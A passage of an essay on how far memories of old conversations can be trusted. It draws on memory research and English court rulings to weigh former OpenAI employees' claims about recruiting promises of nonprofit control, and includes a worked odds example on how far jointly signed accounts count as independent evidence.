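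Retelling a story for a purpose also affects how people remember it. *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories* reports experiments in which people read a story and then wrote about a character from a particular point of view, for example in a letter of complaint. When they later recalled the original story, their errors tended to fit that point of view. An employee who recruited for OpenAI in 2021 and campaigned against its restructuring in 2025 had retold the same history for two opposite purposes.

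### How beliefs about an employer shift after hiring

The closest research concerns the psychological contract. Robinson, Kraatz and Rousseau (1994), in *Changing Obligations and the Psychological Contract*, followed business school alumni through their first two years in a job, during which the alumni came to believe that they owed their employers less and were owed more. Thomas and Anderson (1998) found that British Army recruits also came to think their employer owed them more.

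An employee could therefore leave OpenAI sincerely believing that it owed them something they had not expected when they signed. But the researchers asked alumni what they believed at each point, and did not test whether they remembered their original beliefs. People may have had good reasons to expect more, such as a manager's later promise. Changed expectations become a memory problem only if the employee assumes they had the same expectations when they were recruited, the kind of mistake Ross described.

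Complaints of broken promises are also common. Robinson and Rousseau (1994), in *Violating the Psychological Contract*, surveyed 128 management graduates just after recruitment and again two years later, and about 55% reported that their employer had violated the psychological contract. Similar complaints from some OpenAI staff are therefore weak evidence that the company treated recruits unusually badly, and their accounts of what it promised matter more than how disappointed they are.

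### Why judges came to prefer documents

English judges have dealt with this research more directly than most courts. Their rulings don't bind a court in California, but the reasoning applies to anyone weighing old conversations. In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse*, a 2013 commercial case, George Leggatt had to assess evidence about events several years earlier. In the part of his judgment titled *Evidence based on recollection* (Leggatt, 2013), he wrote that the legal system had not sufficiently absorbed a century of research on memory. He identified two common errors, thinking that a vivid memory is more likely to be accurate and that a confident witness is more likely to be right.

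Baker (2021) explains that Leggatt, the judge in *Gestmin v Credit Suisse*, thought that preparing for trial interferes with witnesses' memories. A witness often makes a statement long after the events, usually drafted by a lawyer, and then rereads it along with other documents. By the time of the trial, the witness may be remembering the statement more than the conversation. In a passage that Reed Smith quotes, Leggatt concluded that a judge in a commercial case should place "little, if any, reliance" on recollections of what people said, and should instead draw inferences from documents and known facts. Courts now cite the judgment routinely, according to Lewis Silkin's *A net from which there is no escape* (2021).

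Leggatt repeated his warning in 2017 in *Blue v Ashley*, a case unusually similar to a dispute about a recruiting promise. Jeffrey Blue, a banker, said that in a pub the retail owner Mike Ashley had promised him £15 million if he could get the share price of Ashley's company above £8. The trial took place about four and a half years after the conversation, the same delay as between Altman's remarks and the brief. Leggatt accepted that Ashley had said something of the kind, but found that nobody there could reasonably have taken it as a serious offer. Blue therefore lost, even though he remembered the gist correctly.

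The Court of Appeal limited the influence of *Gestmin* in *Kogan v Martin* (2019). Julia Kogan and Nicholas Martin, a former couple, disagreed about whether she had helped write the screenplay for the film *Florence Foster Jenkins*. The trial judge relied on *Gestmin* and found for Martin. The appeal judges ordered a new trial. They said *Gestmin* had not laid down a general rule, and that a judge must consider all the evidence and explain why they reject a witness's account. They also pointed out that companies in commercial disputes produce many documents, whereas people who live together mostly talk. At the second trial the judge recognised Kogan as a joint author and gave her a 20% share.

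OpenAI's founders negotiated by email, so the documents deserve more trust than anyone's testimony about what they told each other. A recruiter talking to a candidate over lunch left no such record, so the lack of a written promise is only slight evidence that no recruiter made one. A missing document matters more if someone would normally have written it, and 33 Bedford Row's *The importance of contemporary documents* notes that a judge may then draw inferences from its absence. If OpenAI had promised every recruit lasting nonprofit control, the promise would probably appear in some offer letter, interview guide or follow-up email.

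A written note can also be wrong. Hill Dickinson's *Encoding of memories, witness and documentary evidence* describes *Jaffé v Greybull*, in which two witnesses whom the judge considered honest disagreed about what was said at a meeting eight years earlier. One of them had written a note within a day of the meeting, but the judge still had to consider whether it was reliable, because a person can misunderstand a speaker and then carefully write down what they misunderstood.

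### What the twelve could reliably remember

In their brief, the former employees said that it was common to cite OpenAI's governance in conversations with candidates. Memory supports this sort of claim best, because it describes a recurring theme rather than a particular conversation. Those who had interviewed candidates would also have repeated the point themselves, and most studies find that people remember their own words better than other people's, though Stafford and colleagues found the reverse in 1987.

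Their account of the late-2020 meeting is somewhat weaker. Altman probably did tell staff that nonprofit oversight was important, since he often said similar things. But because he said them often, they may have combined several meetings into one, as Dean did with Nixon's remarks about money. The date is more credible because the group that founded Anthropic left OpenAI around then, which gave staff a memorable event to date the meeting by.

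The exact words attributed to Altman at that meeting deserve little weight, since even news reports written from the same document changed its emphasis. All Global News describes OpenAI as "assuring potential hires" that nonprofit control was critical to the mission, but the sentence it quotes from the brief says only that people cited the governance structure. "Assuring" is closer to promising, and that change happened in a single rewrite, without a four-year gap.

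Memory is least reliable about whether a speaker said that the nonprofit was in control or that it would stay in control, the detail that matters most for a broken promise. The two statements differ by a word or two, and a listener could naturally infer the second from the first. By 2025 the witnesses had also spent months arguing that nonprofit control should continue. In the parts of the brief quoted in the press, the twelve didn't claim to remember hearing that the nonprofit would stay in control, which counts in the brief's favour.

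Sutskever would probably remember if the founders had agreed on a promise to remain a nonprofit. But people forget most of what they say, so his denial is weak evidence that neither he nor anyone else gave an individual recruit such an assurance in 2015.

### Why twelve signatures are not twelve memories

Witnesses who talk to each other can pick up details they never saw. Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) showed pairs of people films of the same event from different angles, so each person could see some things the other couldn't. Some pairs then discussed what they had seen. Of those who did, 71% later reported at least one detail they could only have learned from their partner. Ito and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect of discussion between witnesses in ten countries.

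The same thing seems to have happened in the investigation of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Three employees of a vehicle-hire company had seen Timothy McVeigh collect the truck he used. At first, only one said McVeigh had an accomplice with him. After the employees talked to each other, the other two also remembered a second man. The FBI eventually concluded that the first witness had confused McVeigh's visit with that of an unrelated customer.

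Matching accounts of a recruiting conversation are much stronger evidence if they are independent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a former employee has a 60% chance of saying that recruiters cited nonprofit control if they did, and a 20% chance if they didn't. One such account triples the odds that they did, because 60 ÷ 20 = 3. Twelve independent accounts multiply the odds by 3¹², or 531,441, but twelve accounts that all rely on one person's memory only triple them.

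| How the twelve accounts relate | Odds multiplied by | Probability, starting from odds of 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All rely on one person's memory | 3 | 23% |
| One memory, and each of the other eleven signatures multiplies the odds by 1.2 | About 22 | 69% |
| Three separate groups, each relying on one memory | 27 | 73% |
| Twelve independent memories | 531,441 | 99.998% |

The second row is probably the most realistic for a jointly signed brief. Someone who remembered things differently could have refused to sign or asked the lawyer to change the text, so each signature is some evidence even if the signer added no memory of their own. The value of 1.2 is a guess.

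Even if the twelve people had never met, their agreement wouldn't justify odds of half a million to one. They might all have misremembered for the same reason, such as having read the same article about OpenAI's structure. If there were a 1% chance that all twelve would give a false account for such a reason, their agreement could multiply the odds that the account was true by at most 100.

This doesn't mean the twelve coordinated a false story. Starting odds of 1 to 10 are far too low for the claim that recruiters mentioned nonprofit control, since OpenAI's own announcements made that likely. The calculation matters more for a surprising claim, such as an explicit promise that the nonprofit would never give up control. Testimony to such a promise from two people who had never discussed it would be stronger evidence than a dozen more signatures on a shared text.

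### What would make an account stronger

Notes written soon after a conversation would help most. Vanderbilt University's *Brown-Schmidt's study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation* (2023) reports that writing such notes improves later recall, and that the notes may be more complete than anything the writer could remember later. But they still leave things out. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin cite a comparison of recorded interviews with children and the notes experienced investigators took during them. The notes were meant to be word for word, but they omitted 25% of the relevant details and 57% of what the investigators themselves had said. A candidate's notes might likewise record a recruiter's "yes" but not whether the question was "Is the nonprofit in control?" or "Will it always be?"

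Messages to friends could be almost as good. A candidate who texted a partner in 2021 to say "They told me the nonprofit can never lose control, so I'm turning Google down" would have left dated evidence of what they understood and why it mattered. It would still be only the candidate's version of what the recruiter said, but they would have written it before hindsight or the dispute could influence their account.

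A historian would need to interview people who kept no records separately, before showing any of them the brief or another person's account. The first question should be open, such as how the person decided to join, because a question about nonprofit control could suggest the answer. A second interview some months later would also be useful. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin report that details that appear in one interview but not another are more likely to be wrong, and that less consistent witnesses are less accurate even about the details they repeat.

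The interviewer should also let people say that they remember only the general meaning. According to the NSW Bar Association's *Conversational evidence*, an Australian judge has ruled that witnesses who recall only the gist of a conversation should give it in indirect speech. After five years, an honest witness may be able to say only "She told me that the nonprofit was in charge," without claiming to remember her exact words.

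Old documents can help recover the wording if the interviewer first records what the person remembers without them. People are better at recognising the original words of a conversation than at producing them. An interviewer with a genuine recruiting email could mix it with altered versions, one saying that the nonprofit "controls" the company and another that it "will always control" it, and ask former recruits which one they received. If people who hadn't seen the email since they joined reliably picked out the real one, their memory of what OpenAI told them would deserve much more trust.
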